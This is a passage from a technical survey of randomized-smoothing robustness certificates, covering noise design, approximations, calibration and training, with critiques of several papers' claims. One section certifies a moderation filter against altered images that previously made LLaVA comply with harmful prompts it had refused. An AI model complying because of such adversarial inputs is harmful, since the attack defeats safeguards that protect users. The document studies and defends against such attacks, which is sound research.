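- For open-ended questions, the oracle compares each new reply with the earlier ones. If it has the same meaning as one of them, that answer gets another vote. If not, the reply becomes a new answer with one vote.

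The last version defines the answers using replies from the same draws it counts. A careful user would follow CERTIFY and choose a reference answer from a first batch of draws, then count the replies that match it in a second batch.

The experiments used the moderation version, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. Earlier researchers had collected harmful prompts that a model refuses and shown that sending an altered image with the prompt could make the model comply. Seferis and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image. When most of the replies are refusals, the certificate guarantees that the majority label stays "harmless" for every change to the image within the radius. For one of the prompts they plotted, LLaVA gave mostly harmful replies to the noisy images, so there was no harmless majority to certify. The method doesn't cover changes to the prompt.

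The oracle can make mistakes. If it mislabels a share ε of the replies, and does so equally often in both directions, then the share q of replies that it labels "harmless" is ε + p(1 − 2ε), where p is the true share. Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.94. The errors move q towards one half, so when q is above one half, ignoring them only makes the radius smaller. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the radius is valid for any oracle with an error rate below one half.

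That conclusion depends on errors being equally common in both directions. Suppose the oracle mistakes 5% of harmful replies for harmless ones and never makes the opposite error. If 48% of the replies are truly harmless, the oracle reports 50.6%, and the majority label is wrong. The theorem still applies to the model and oracle together, because it allows any function as f. So the certificate always shows that the oracle's majority label won't change, but whether that label is correct depends on the oracle's accuracy. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that any single reply from LLaVA is safe, because the smoothed classifier returns a label, not a reply.

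### Replacing the noisy evaluations with an approximation

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, a method from Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the original input instead of on noisy copies. It calculates how the network's internal features would respond to a small change in each input feature, and assumes that this response stays linear under the noise. Gaussian noise on the input then produces roughly Gaussian class scores. The method adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer, then replaces the resulting spread of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Finally, it draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often A has the highest probability, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius as usual.

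These draws take little compute because they don't require running the network. The time per image fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On the Raspberry Pi, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

Lin and colleagues don't prove their claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee. The confidence bound covers the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the votes that f would actually cast. They prove that replacing Gaussian scores with a Dirichlet distribution causes little error when the scores vary little, but they don't calculate the error for each image or subtract it from p_A. The proof also assumes that the scores are Gaussian, which relies on a linear approximation meant for small changes, while noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

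The published results for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing suggest that the difference is large. The tests added noise with σ = 0.5 to CIFAR-10 images and used networks trained without noisy images. At radius zero, ordinary sampling gave a certified accuracy of 8.4%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gave 85.4%. Sampling error can't explain this gap, because each image had 100,000 draws. Ordinary sampling measures the votes directly, so the networks do fail on most noisy images, and the higher figure can't be a valid certified accuracy for the same smoothed classifier.

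### Learning to predict the vote

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, also replaces sampling with a single run of a network, but it measures the resulting errors. They first collect the vote shares that f produces on noisy copies of each training input. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the original input. The surrogate starts as a copy of f, and they retrain only its final part.

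The surrogate may overstate p_A, so Park and colleagues use a separate set of inputs to calculate a safety margin. For each one, they sample noisy copies and calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the class the surrogate chose. The error is the surrogate's prediction minus this bound. They choose a margin large enough to cover, say, 99% of these errors. For a new input, they subtract the margin from the surrogate's prediction and put the result into the radius formula. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 and the margin is 0.05, the radius with σ = 0.5 is again 0.64.

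The method's certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved by ordinary sampling, which used up to 10,000 draws per input. Collecting the training votes takes so much computation that the method yields a net saving only after about 100,000 queries.

The surrogate's guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's because it is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs and not for each input separately. CERTIFY's failure probability applies to every input, however unusual, and rerunning it with fresh samples gives another chance of a correct bound. The surrogate gives the same answer every time, so if it overstates p_A for a particular image by more than the margin, it will do so on every run.

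An attacker makes this worse, because Park and colleagues assume that the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the surrogate is overconfident. The certificate also applies to g, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer. A positive radius means that, with high probability, the two agree at the original input. After a perturbation within that radius, g still gives the same answer, but the surrogate may not.

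### Controlling false approvals under attack

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also offers a marginal guarantee, but for perturbed inputs. Its method, ProxC, decides whether to approve a prediction at a fixed radius r. It adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. The user sets a limit, such as 5% of inputs, on how often ProxC may approve a prediction that an attacker has changed (a false approval).

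To choose the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs. Apart from a small failure probability, an input that has a certificate can't lead to a false approval, because no perturbation within r changes its prediction. They therefore look only at the inputs without a certificate and raise the threshold until ProxC approves few enough of them.

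The limit has to be stricter than 5%, because an attacker can also try to increase the chance of approval. Since that chance is an average over Gaussian noise, the smoothing theorem limits how fast it can rise. To keep false approvals under attack below 5%, the rate measured on unaltered inputs must be below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calculation adds one imaginary false approval to allow for the next input. With 500 calibration inputs, the measured rate is therefore at least 1/501, or about 0.2%, so no threshold can meet the limit at r = 0.75. This explains why Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result for the basic method at that radius.

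On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and r = 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the images and ProxC approved 56.1%. With ProxC, the certification step took one run of the network instead of 1,950. Choosing the class by majority vote still took 50 runs on noisy copies, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39. At r = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 54.7% of the images and ProxC approved 29.0%.

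A heavier calibration, with up to 20,000 draws for each calibration input, helps at larger radii. It bounds the effect of an attack on each calibration input separately, which is less wasteful than tightening the overall limit. With a vision transformer, this raised the approved share at r = 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8% and made approvals possible at r = 0.75. The computation needed for each new input stayed the same.

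ProxC can also act as a filter, so that only the inputs that fail it go on to the full certificate. At r = 0.14, 72.4% of the images passed this two-step test, with an average of 829 runs each. The share is slightly higher than for ordinary smoothing because it includes some images that passed ProxC but would have failed the full certificate.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC for tasks where occasional errors are acceptable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if ProxC approves 56% of them, up to 9% of those approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The limit is also an average, so the rate of false approvals may be higher for a rare class. The guarantee no longer holds if the unaltered inputs stop resembling the calibration set.

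## Matching the noise to the features and the attack

Adding Gaussian noise with the same σ to every feature certifies an ℓ2 ball, but the changes many attackers can make do not fit that shape. One attacker may be able to change only a few pixels, while another controls only some entries in a network log. Other kinds of noise certify other regions, and a certificate is useful only if its region contains the changes the attacker can make.

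### Noise for a limit on the total change

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|. Uniform noise gives the shortest proof for it. Suppose each feature gets an independent draw between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. Moving x by δ moves the cube, and at most a share ‖δ‖₁/2λ of the old cube lies outside the new one. The base classifier f gives every point in the overlap the same class as before, so the probability of class A falls by at most that share. A keeps its majority whenever

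‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|z|/λ), gives an ℓ1 radius of λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). Gaussian noise gives an ℓ1 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same as its ℓ2 radius, because ‖δ‖₂ is never larger than ‖δ‖₁.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives all three radii in one way. Let p be the combined probability of every class except A. It starts at 1 − p_A, and A is safe until p reaches 1/2. For a given noise and norm, find the fastest rate at which p could grow per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier and the direction. Growing by a small amount dp then takes a distance of at least dp/rate(p), so the certified radius is

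R = ∫ dp / rate(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2.

The rate is 1/(2λ) for uniform noise, p/λ for Laplace noise and φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ for Gaussian noise, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Integrating each rate gives the formulas above. For noise distributions that are hard to handle this way, Yang and colleagues also divide the noise into surfaces of equal density and compute an exact table of radii, which is practical when the surfaces are spheres or cubes.

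The table compares the ℓ1 radii when the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 1.55 | 2.20 |

Uniform noise does best at moderate values of p_A, and Laplace noise does best when f is almost unanimous. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, uniform noise did clearly better. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, they certified 49% of ImageNet images with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 59% and 39%. At a radius of 4, they were 25% and 14% on ImageNet, and 18% and 3% on CIFAR-10. The radius certified with uniform noise can never exceed λ, so certifying a radius of 4 requires noise that can change a pixel by more than four times the difference between black and white.

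An example with two features shows why the cube suits ℓ1. If the noise fills a shape evenly, a small shift moves a strip of the shape outside its original position, and the strip is as wide as the shape appears when viewed along the direction of the shift. Viewed along either axis, a square of area 1 is 1 wide and a disc of area 1 is 1.13 wide, so less of the square moves outside its original position when the attacker changes one feature. Viewed along the diagonal, the square is 1.41 wide and the disc is still 1.13, so the disc is better against an ℓ2 attacker, who can move equally far in every direction. Yang and colleagues prove a general version, in which the best shape for a norm is its Wulff crystal, which physicists have studied since 1901 as the equilibrium shape of a crystal.

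### Why an ℓ∞ guarantee shrinks as features are added

If an attack changes all d features by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius R covers it only when that amount is at most R/√d. A radius of 1 therefore allows only about two thirds of an intensity level per feature on the 224 × 224 photograph. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a radius of 0.5 allows 2.3 levels, but the common CIFAR-10 test allows changes of eight levels, which require a radius of about 1.7. Eight levels on the photograph would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 draws, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2 on pixels scaled to 0–1.

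Noise whose ℓ∞ radius has no d in its formula can still have this problem. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), which certifies an ℓ∞ radius of λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). But the typical size of this noise on each feature grows in proportion to dλ. On a CIFAR-10 image, with p_A = 0.9 and the standard deviation on each feature held at 0.5, it certifies a change of about 0.12 levels per pixel value, compared with 2.9 for Gaussian noise.

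Yang and colleagues prove that when d is large, no choice of noise lets smoothing achieve useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√d. The result applies to smoothing that uses only how often f returns each class on noisy inputs.

The Gaussian case shows where the √d comes from. Suppose an attack δ changes every feature by ε, some up and some down. If we sum the features, with a minus sign on those that went down, the attack moves the sum by dε, while independent noise moves it by only about σ√d. Once ε is well above σ/√d, a base classifier could use this sum to tell noisy copies of x from those of x + δ almost every time, and give them different classes. The votes at x cannot rule out such a classifier. Certifying a fixed ε therefore requires σ to grow like √d, and the noise eventually hides the image.

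The condition about class frequencies matters because methods that use other information can do better. Bound-based verifiers, which use the network's weights, can certify about a third of CIFAR-10 images at the eight-level radius.

### Measuring more than the votes

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) keeps Gaussian smoothing and estimates both A's smoothed probability and its gradient. Estimating the gradient requires only labels from f. The estimate is the sum of the noise vectors of the copies that f labels A, divided by the total number of copies and by σ².

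The gradient helps because the worst base classifier in the usual proof has a flat boundary, which gives the smoothed classifier g the steepest possible gradient for its p_A. If the measured gradient is less steep, the base classifier f cannot be that worst case, and the certified radius can be larger. For ℓ2, the new worst case is a base classifier that returns A between two parallel planes.

In the earlier example where f returns B only in a band around zero, the usual certified radius at zero is 0.1, although the true radius is infinite. The gradient there is zero by symmetry, and using that fact raises the certified radius to about 0.43.

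The certified region is convex but no longer a ball. It extends furthest in the direction that raises A's probability and least in the opposite direction. The ℓ2 radius is the shortest distance from the input to the region's edge, so it improves little in practice. Mohapatra and colleagues report much larger gains for ℓ1 and for changes confined to one colour channel, and some improvement for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

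They also prove that the ℓ∞ limit cannot apply to every method of this kind. A Gaussian-smoothed probability equals its Taylor series everywhere, so its derivatives at x together determine g at every other input. Someone who knew them all could compute the exact safe region, but nobody can measure them all. For the photograph, the matrix of second derivatives alone has about 23 billion entries, and even the gradient needs specially designed estimators to keep the number of samples manageable. The theorem shows only that the proof of the limit no longer applies, not that the exact region is large in ℓ∞.

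*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) lists four more "gray-box" certificates from 2020 to 2023. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 and 2025 that combines smoothing with a Lipschitz constant of the base model. That constant has to be computed from the weights, so the user can no longer certify a model from its outputs alone.

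### Features on different scales

A medical record might contain a blood pressure of 130 and a potassium level of 4.1. Noise with σ = 1 would barely affect the first and would make the second meaningless, so each feature i needs its own noise level σᵢ. The certificate follows from a change of units. Dividing every feature by its σᵢ turns the noise into ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the usual theorem then covers every δ with

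√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The region is an ellipsoid, longer along features with more noise. With p_A = 0.9, σ = 10 for blood pressure and σ = 0.2 for potassium, it covers a change of up to 12.8 in blood pressure alone or 0.26 in potassium alone, and smaller changes to both together.

Hong and colleagues prove the same result for other noise distributions and norms. Their method, UCAN, also uses neural networks to set the σᵢ. They report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii. Such comparisons need care because an ellipsoid has no single radius. The largest ball inside it has radius Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the smallest σᵢ, which is 0.26 in the example, so one feature with little noise makes the ball small even if the region extends far in other directions. The proof assumes the same σᵢ at x and x + δ. If a network sets the noise from the input, the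 attacker's change can alter the noise, and the certificate requires a further argument.

### Features with constraints

Noise can also produce impossible inputs, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic. Repairing each noisy copy, for instance by moving it to the nearest possible record, does not invalidate the certificate, because the same rule applies to every copy and so counts as part of the base classifier.

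Discarding impossible copies and counting votes among the rest is riskier. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a case where a filter discards nine copies in ten, so a class with 90% of the remaining votes has only 9% of all draws. The smoothing theorem limits how fast the 9% can change as x moves, but the share of copies that survives the filter changes too, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 90%.

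They show that the usual formula remains valid if the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The blood-pressure rule gives a convex set, but a rule that a setting must be either below −1 or above 1 does not. Suppose f labels the lower part of that set A and the upper part B, σ is 1, and x is −0.1. A gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because by symmetry g changes class at 0, only 0.1 away. For any share of the surviving votes between one half and one, Khilji and colleagues can construct a filter that puts the class change as close to x as they like.

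Their correction divides by the total number of draws, including discarded ones. If s_A and s_B are the shares of all draws that survive and get class A or B, the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

In the example, s_A is 0.184 and s_B is 0.136, so the formula gives exactly 0.1. It needs no condition on the shape of the allowed set and no extra runs of the model, but it can be far too cautious. In another example, where the class change is again 0.1 away, the formula gives 0.04, while a bound based on how widely the surviving noise spreads gives 0.095.

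The certified region in all these cases is an ℓ2 ball. If the features also satisfy an exact equation, such as percentages that must add up to 100, both the noise and the ball stay within the inputs that satisfy it. Khilji and colleagues found that the usual formula gave radii that were too large for AuditVotes, a published confidence filter, with verified class changes inside them.

### Flags and other discrete features

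Gaussian noise is poorly suited to a flag, a feature that is either 0 or 1. With σ = 0.25, it turns a 0 into values such as 0.2 or −0.1, which no real input contains. If the software rounds these values to 0 or 1, the flag flips only when the noise exceeds 0.5, about 2.3% of the time. An attacker who flips the flag changes the input by 1. Certifying a radius of 1 with σ = 0.25 would require p_A to be above Φ(4), or 0.99997, but 100,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 0.95.

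Noise that flips bits is a better match. The proof still requires finding the worst base classifier, but we can now find it by counting. Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2, p_A is 0.9, and the attacker flips one bit. Only that bit matters, since the noise on the others is the same at both inputs. The attacked bit has its original value in 80% of the noisy copies of x but in only 20% of the noisy copies of the altered input.

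The worst base classifier returns A on all the copies with the original value and on half of those with the flipped value. Copies with the flipped value make up 20% of the copies of x, so half of them is the remaining 10%. They make up 80% of the copies of the altered input, so half is 40%. The lowest possible probability of A after the attack is therefore 20% + 40% = 60%, which certifies the prediction against one flip. The same calculation for two flips gives 30%, so there is no certificate for two.

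Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, made this calculation fast for large inputs. If the attacker changes r bits, the noisy copies can be grouped by how many of those r bits the noise has flipped. This gives only r + 1 groups, however many bits the input has.

They also allow different flip probabilities for ones and zeros. This matters for networks of papers, people or web pages, where most pairs have no link. In a citation network of 2,810 papers, flipping each possible link with probability 0.01 would add about 28 false links per paper, when the average paper has six real ones. Adding links with a low probability and deleting them with a higher one keeps the network recognisable. The certified region is every input that differs from the original by at most a stated number of additions and a stated number of deletions.

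### Attacks on a few parts of the input

An attacker may control only a few pixels of an image or a few accounts in a social network, but be able to change those substantially. Hierarchical smoothing, the method of Scholten and colleagues, selects each pixel or account with probability q and adds noise only to the selected ones. It certifies predictions against every perturbation that changes at most r pixels or accounts and has a total length of at most ε. These perturbations form a set of low-dimensional slices through the usual ball.

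The proof gives the base classifier a list of which parts received noise, which can only make the worst case worse. If any changed part received no noise, the worst base classifier can see the change. All r changed parts receive noise with probability qʳ, so it returns A on the other 1 − qʳ of the copies of x, which are no help at the altered input. With Gaussian noise, the probability of A after the attack is then at least

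qʳ Φ(Φ⁻¹((p_A − 1 + qʳ)/qʳ) − ε/σ).

With q = 0.9, r = 1, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.95, this stays above one half up to ε = 0.73. Ordinary smoothing certifies up to ε = 0.82 at the same σ and p_A. Hierarchical smoothing certifies a larger radius than ordinary smoothing only if leaving some parts clean raises p_A, or allows a larger σ, by enough to close this gap. It also requires qʳ to be above one half, which limits r to at most 6 when q is 0.9.

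### Combining discrete and continuous noise

Many inputs mix flags with measurements, or text with images. Certifying the two parts separately and combining the results is unsound. In the bit-flip example, p_A = 0.9 certifies the class against one flipped bit. If the input also has continuous features with Gaussian noise and σ = 0.5, the same p_A certifies it against an ℓ2 change of up to 0.64 in those features. An attacker who makes both changes at once can still change the class.

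To see this, take the worst base classifier for the bit flip and let the half it needs be everything on one side of a flat boundary through x. A continuous change of length ‖δ‖ away from that side reduces the probability of A to

0.2 + 0.8 Φ(−‖δ‖/σ),

which reaches one half at ‖δ‖ = 0.16. The joint certificate is therefore one flipped bit together with an ℓ2 change of up to 0.16.

Delattre and colleagues derive this kind of joint certificate for any discrete noise combined with Gaussian noise. For each discrete change the attacker could make, a computer solves one equation in one unknown. The result is a set of pairs, each giving a limit on the number of discrete changes and a limit on the size of the continuous change made with them. In a test on census records, a linear classifier kept a certified accuracy above 30% out to an ℓ2 radius of 1.9 when the attacker could not change any categories.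 When the attacker could change two, the method certified nothing beyond a radius of 0.75.

The main test was a safety filter for captioned pictures in which the image and caption were each harmless alone but harmful together. With the joint certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token (a word or part of a word) to the caption, compared with 3.99 for image changes alone. These radii look large because the filter labels an input unsafe if the probability of "unsafe" under noise is above 0.0046%, rather than using a majority vote. Four "unsafe" results in 10,000 are enough. With σ = 1, an input that gets "unsafe" on half its noisy copies already has a radius of 3.9 under this rule. The low threshold makes the unsafe label hard to remove, but it makes false alarms likely on harmless inputs. Even with this threshold, the joint certificate covered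 only 0.33 tokens on average when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the caption.

### A worked case: detecting network intrusions

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that read a description of a network connection and label it as normal or as a type of attack. The attacker directly controls some features, such as the destination port, the packet sizes and the flags. Others depend on the remote server or emerge from the whole exchange. Li adds Gaussian noise only to the directly controllable features, 14 in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset and 25 in HIKARI-2021. The certified region is an ℓ2 ball in those features, with every other feature unchanged.

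With so few features, the ℓ∞ limit matters little. A change of up to 0.05 in each of 14 features has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.05 × √14 = 0.187. With σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy at that radius was 69.4% for one model and 55.0% for the other. On HIKARI-2021, where the required radius is 0.25, it was 65.0% and 100%. Li used only 200 draws because each one runs a model with eight billion parameters. At this noise level, 200 draws limit the radius to 0.456, which is too small to certify a change of 0.15 in each of the 14 features, since that needs a radius of 0.56.

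The treatment of flags is less convincing. Li reports certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii from 0.05 to 0.15 and argues that the certificate is conservative for flags, because an attacker inside such a ball cannot push a flag past the rounding threshold of 0.5. This is true, but only because the ball contains no flipped flags, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who flips one. Setting a flag in a packet changes it from 0 to 1, which is a larger change than any of these radii allows, and five of the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 are flags of this kind.

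Rounding does offer some protection that the Gaussian formula doesn't count. If the model sees only rounded flags, noise with σ = 0.25 flips each one with probability 2.3%. The bit-flip calculation then certifies a single flipped flag, with nothing else changed, once p_A is above 0.988, while the Gaussian formula requires 0.99997. The experiment used 200 draws, which cannot establish a p_A above 0.966, so it could not have issued that certificate.

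More noise might help. With σ = 1, one model's median radius on HIKARI-2021 was 1.83, which would cover a flipped flag if flags keep their values of 0 and 1. The paper says they do, but it also says the data went through a standard scaler, which divides each feature by its standard deviation. A flag's standard deviation is at most 0.5, so under that scaling a flip would change the feature by at least 2, which is still more than the radius. Anyone relying on the certificate would need to check which scale the code uses.

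Categorical features raise a similar problem. A third dataset, RT-IoT2022, numbers 66 network services in order and scales the numbers to 0–1, so neighbouring services are about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.05 therefore covers a switch to a service up to three places away in the list but no further, although the order is irrelevant to an attacker. Li acknowledges that a fully rigorous certificate for such mixed features would need discrete noise. Hybrid smoothing now provides a way to compute one.

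The restriction to directly controllable features also needs checking. Sending larger packets changes the overall flow rate, which Li classifies as only indirectly controllable. An attack that changes both features falls outside the certified region, even if the change in packet size is small.

Restricting the noise had mixed effects on certified accuracy. When trained on the same kind of noise used to certify it, one model scored 76% on CIC-IDS-2018 with restricted noise and 57% with noise on every feature. On HIKARI-2021, the same model scored 82% with restricted noise and 99% with noise on every feature. Where the scores are similar, noise on every feature gives the more useful certificate because it also covers the indirect changes.

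### Adding noise to a transformation

Some attacks change every pixel a lot, but in a way that depends on only one or two numbers. Raising the brightness of the 224 × 224 photograph by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every feature, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 39, more than any practical ℓ2 certificate covers. TSS, the 2020 system that certifies rotations by sampling angles, handles brightness by adding noise to the amount of brightening instead of to the pixels.

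Smoothing over brightness changes means drawing a random number b from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, adding it to every feature, running f, and repeating with a new b. Two successive brightness changes add up to a single brightness change, so an attacker who brightens the image shifts all the noisy copies along a line. The smoothing theorem then applies in one dimension, and g is constant for every brightness change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.99, that limit is 0.23, or 59 intensity levels on every pixel value at once, which is a change with an ℓ2 length of about 90.

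The certified region is a line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so it excludes any image in which the attacker has also altered even one pixel separately. It also excludes images brightened so much that some pixels are clipped at pure white, because those are no longer the original plus a constant.

Contrast works in a similar way. Multiplying the pixel values by one factor and then another is the same as multiplying them by the product of the two factors. The logarithms of the factors therefore add, so smoothing adds the noise to the logarithm of the factor.

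Rotation does not fit this scheme because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so turning an image by 10 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 20 degrees once. TSS therefore relies on its sampled angles and adds noise to the pixels. If the certificate at each sampled angle has radius R, and every rotated image in the range lies within an ℓ2 distance m of a sampled one, the certified region is a thin tube around the curve of rotated images. The prediction then stays the same even if an attacker chooses any angle in the range and also changes the pixels by an ℓ2 distance of less than R − m.

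## Setting the noise level and preparing the base model

For a fixed p_A, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is proportional to σ. But more noise also hides more of the input, so f classifies fewer of the noisy copies correctly and p_A falls. Suppose f labels a photograph correctly on 99% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.25, on 90% at σ = 0.5 and on 70% at σ = 1. The radii are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52, so the first doubling of σ increases the radius and the second reduces it. Starting from p_A = 0.99, doubling σ increases the radius only if p_A stays above 0.878.

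Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet in 2019. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each noise level and certified 500 images, using 100,000 noise draws per image. The table gives the noise level that worked best at each radius.

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 57% |
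| 2.0 | 1 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

The original table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0, which must be an error, because 100,000 draws can't certify a radius above 1.91 at that noise level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists the same 19% next to 44% accuracy on unaltered images, which is the accuracy of the classifier with σ = 1.

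The five rows describe three classifiers, and a user can deploy only one of them. The classifier with σ = 0.25 labels 67% of unaltered images correctly but can't certify a radius above 0.95. The classifier with σ = 1 can certify a radius of 3 but labels only 44% of unaltered images correctly, so its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 can't exceed 44%, compared with 49% for σ = 0.25. Most later papers also report the best σ for each radius, so a row of their results usually mixes several classifiers.

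Larger images tolerate more noise. If we shrink a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, each new pixel averages 16 independent noise values, which reduces noise of σ = 0.5 to 0.125. We can therefore add four times the noise to the larger image, which gives four times the certified radius. The practical gain is smaller than fourfold, because the same visible change covers 16 times as many pixels in the larger image and so has four times the ℓ2 length.

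### Choosing σ for a required radius

An input can be certified at radius r only if the lower bound on p_A is above Φ(r/σ). For r = 1, this threshold is 0.841 at σ = 1 and 0.977 at σ = 0.5. The number of draws limits the certified radius to a multiple of σ, so σ must be at least about r/3.8 with 100,000 draws and r/3.2 with 10,000.

Above that minimum, the best σ depends on how well f classifies noisy inputs, so the user has to find it by experiment. The user prepares a base model for each of a few noise levels, runs CERTIFY on held-out labelled inputs, and compares the models' certified accuracy at r and their accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the 2019 results, the best σ was between a third and a half of the radius, but this is only a rough guide because the comparison covered just three noise levels.

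A thousand draws per input are often enough at this stage, provided r is well below 2.46σ, the limit for that sample size. A poor estimate may lead to a worse choice of σ, but it can't make a later certificate false. The user should then measure the final certified accuracy on inputs that weren't used to choose σ.

### Why σ must not depend on the input

Cohen and colleagues define the smoothed classifier g with a noise level σ that "does not change with the input x", and their proof relies on this. Trying several noise levels on each input and keeping the largest radius breaks this condition. If the procedure picks a different σ at x + δ, it uses a different smoothed classifier there, and the certificate computed at x doesn't apply to it.

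Suppose f takes a single number t and returns A if t is between −1 and 1, and B otherwise. For each input, we calculate the radius at σ = 0.25 and at σ = 2, and return the class with the larger radius. At t = 0, the lower noise level gives A with a radius of 0.96, and the higher one gives B with a radius of 0.60, so the procedure returns A with a claimed radius of 0.96. At t = 0.5, the radii are 0.50 for A and 0.65 for B, so it returns B. The answer has changed within a distance of 0.5, well inside the claimed radius, even though each of the four certificates is true.

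The flaw occurs even when we know every probability exactly, so a smaller α can't fix it. A method that varies σ between inputs needs a proven bound on how much σ can change within the ball, and the radius has to allow for that change.

### Training on noisy inputs

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images usually gives poor certificates. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to high dimensions, where hardly any noisy copies of an input x lie close to x. A noisy photograph looks like nothing in the training set, so the network has not learned to label it. Lin and colleagues found that on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, certified accuracy drops sharply without noise training. Any certificates such a network produces are still valid, but many may be for the wrong class.

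Cohen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images and keep the correct labels, using the same σ as for certification. The network then learns to minimise its average loss over noisy copies. This also limits the loss of a smoothed classifier that averages the network's probabilities, because for the correct class

−log(average probability) ≤ average of −log(probability).

For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 1.20. Reducing the right side lowers an upper bound on the left. The match with g isn't exact, because g counts votes and ignores the network's confidence in each one.

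Noise training somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the model must be retrained for each new σ. Lin and colleagues add that the need for noise training makes smoothing less useful for defending an existing model, since the owner may have to retrain it before the certificates are worth having.

### Training against attacks on the smoothed classifier

Training with noise prepares f for noisy copies of x, but under attack f receives noisy copies of x + δ. In 2019, Salman and colleagues addressed this by attacking the smoothed classifier at each training input, using a few noisy copies, and then training f on noisy copies of the perturbed input with the correct label.

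This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 67% to 65% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and from 44% to 40% for the one used at radius 3. The certificate holds even if the training attack misses the worst perturbation. A weak attack produces a less robust base classifier, so the top class gets fewer votes and the certified radii are smaller.

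Other researchers changed the training objective. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these methods. MACER trains directly for a large certified radius, and Consistency trains the network to give similar answers on different noisy copies of an input. According to figures collected by Carlini and colleagues, MACER reached 57% at radius 0.5 but only 14% at radius 3. An approach that combined several networks also reached 57.0% at radius 0.5 and did better at radius 3, with 21.2%, but each certificate took about three times as long.

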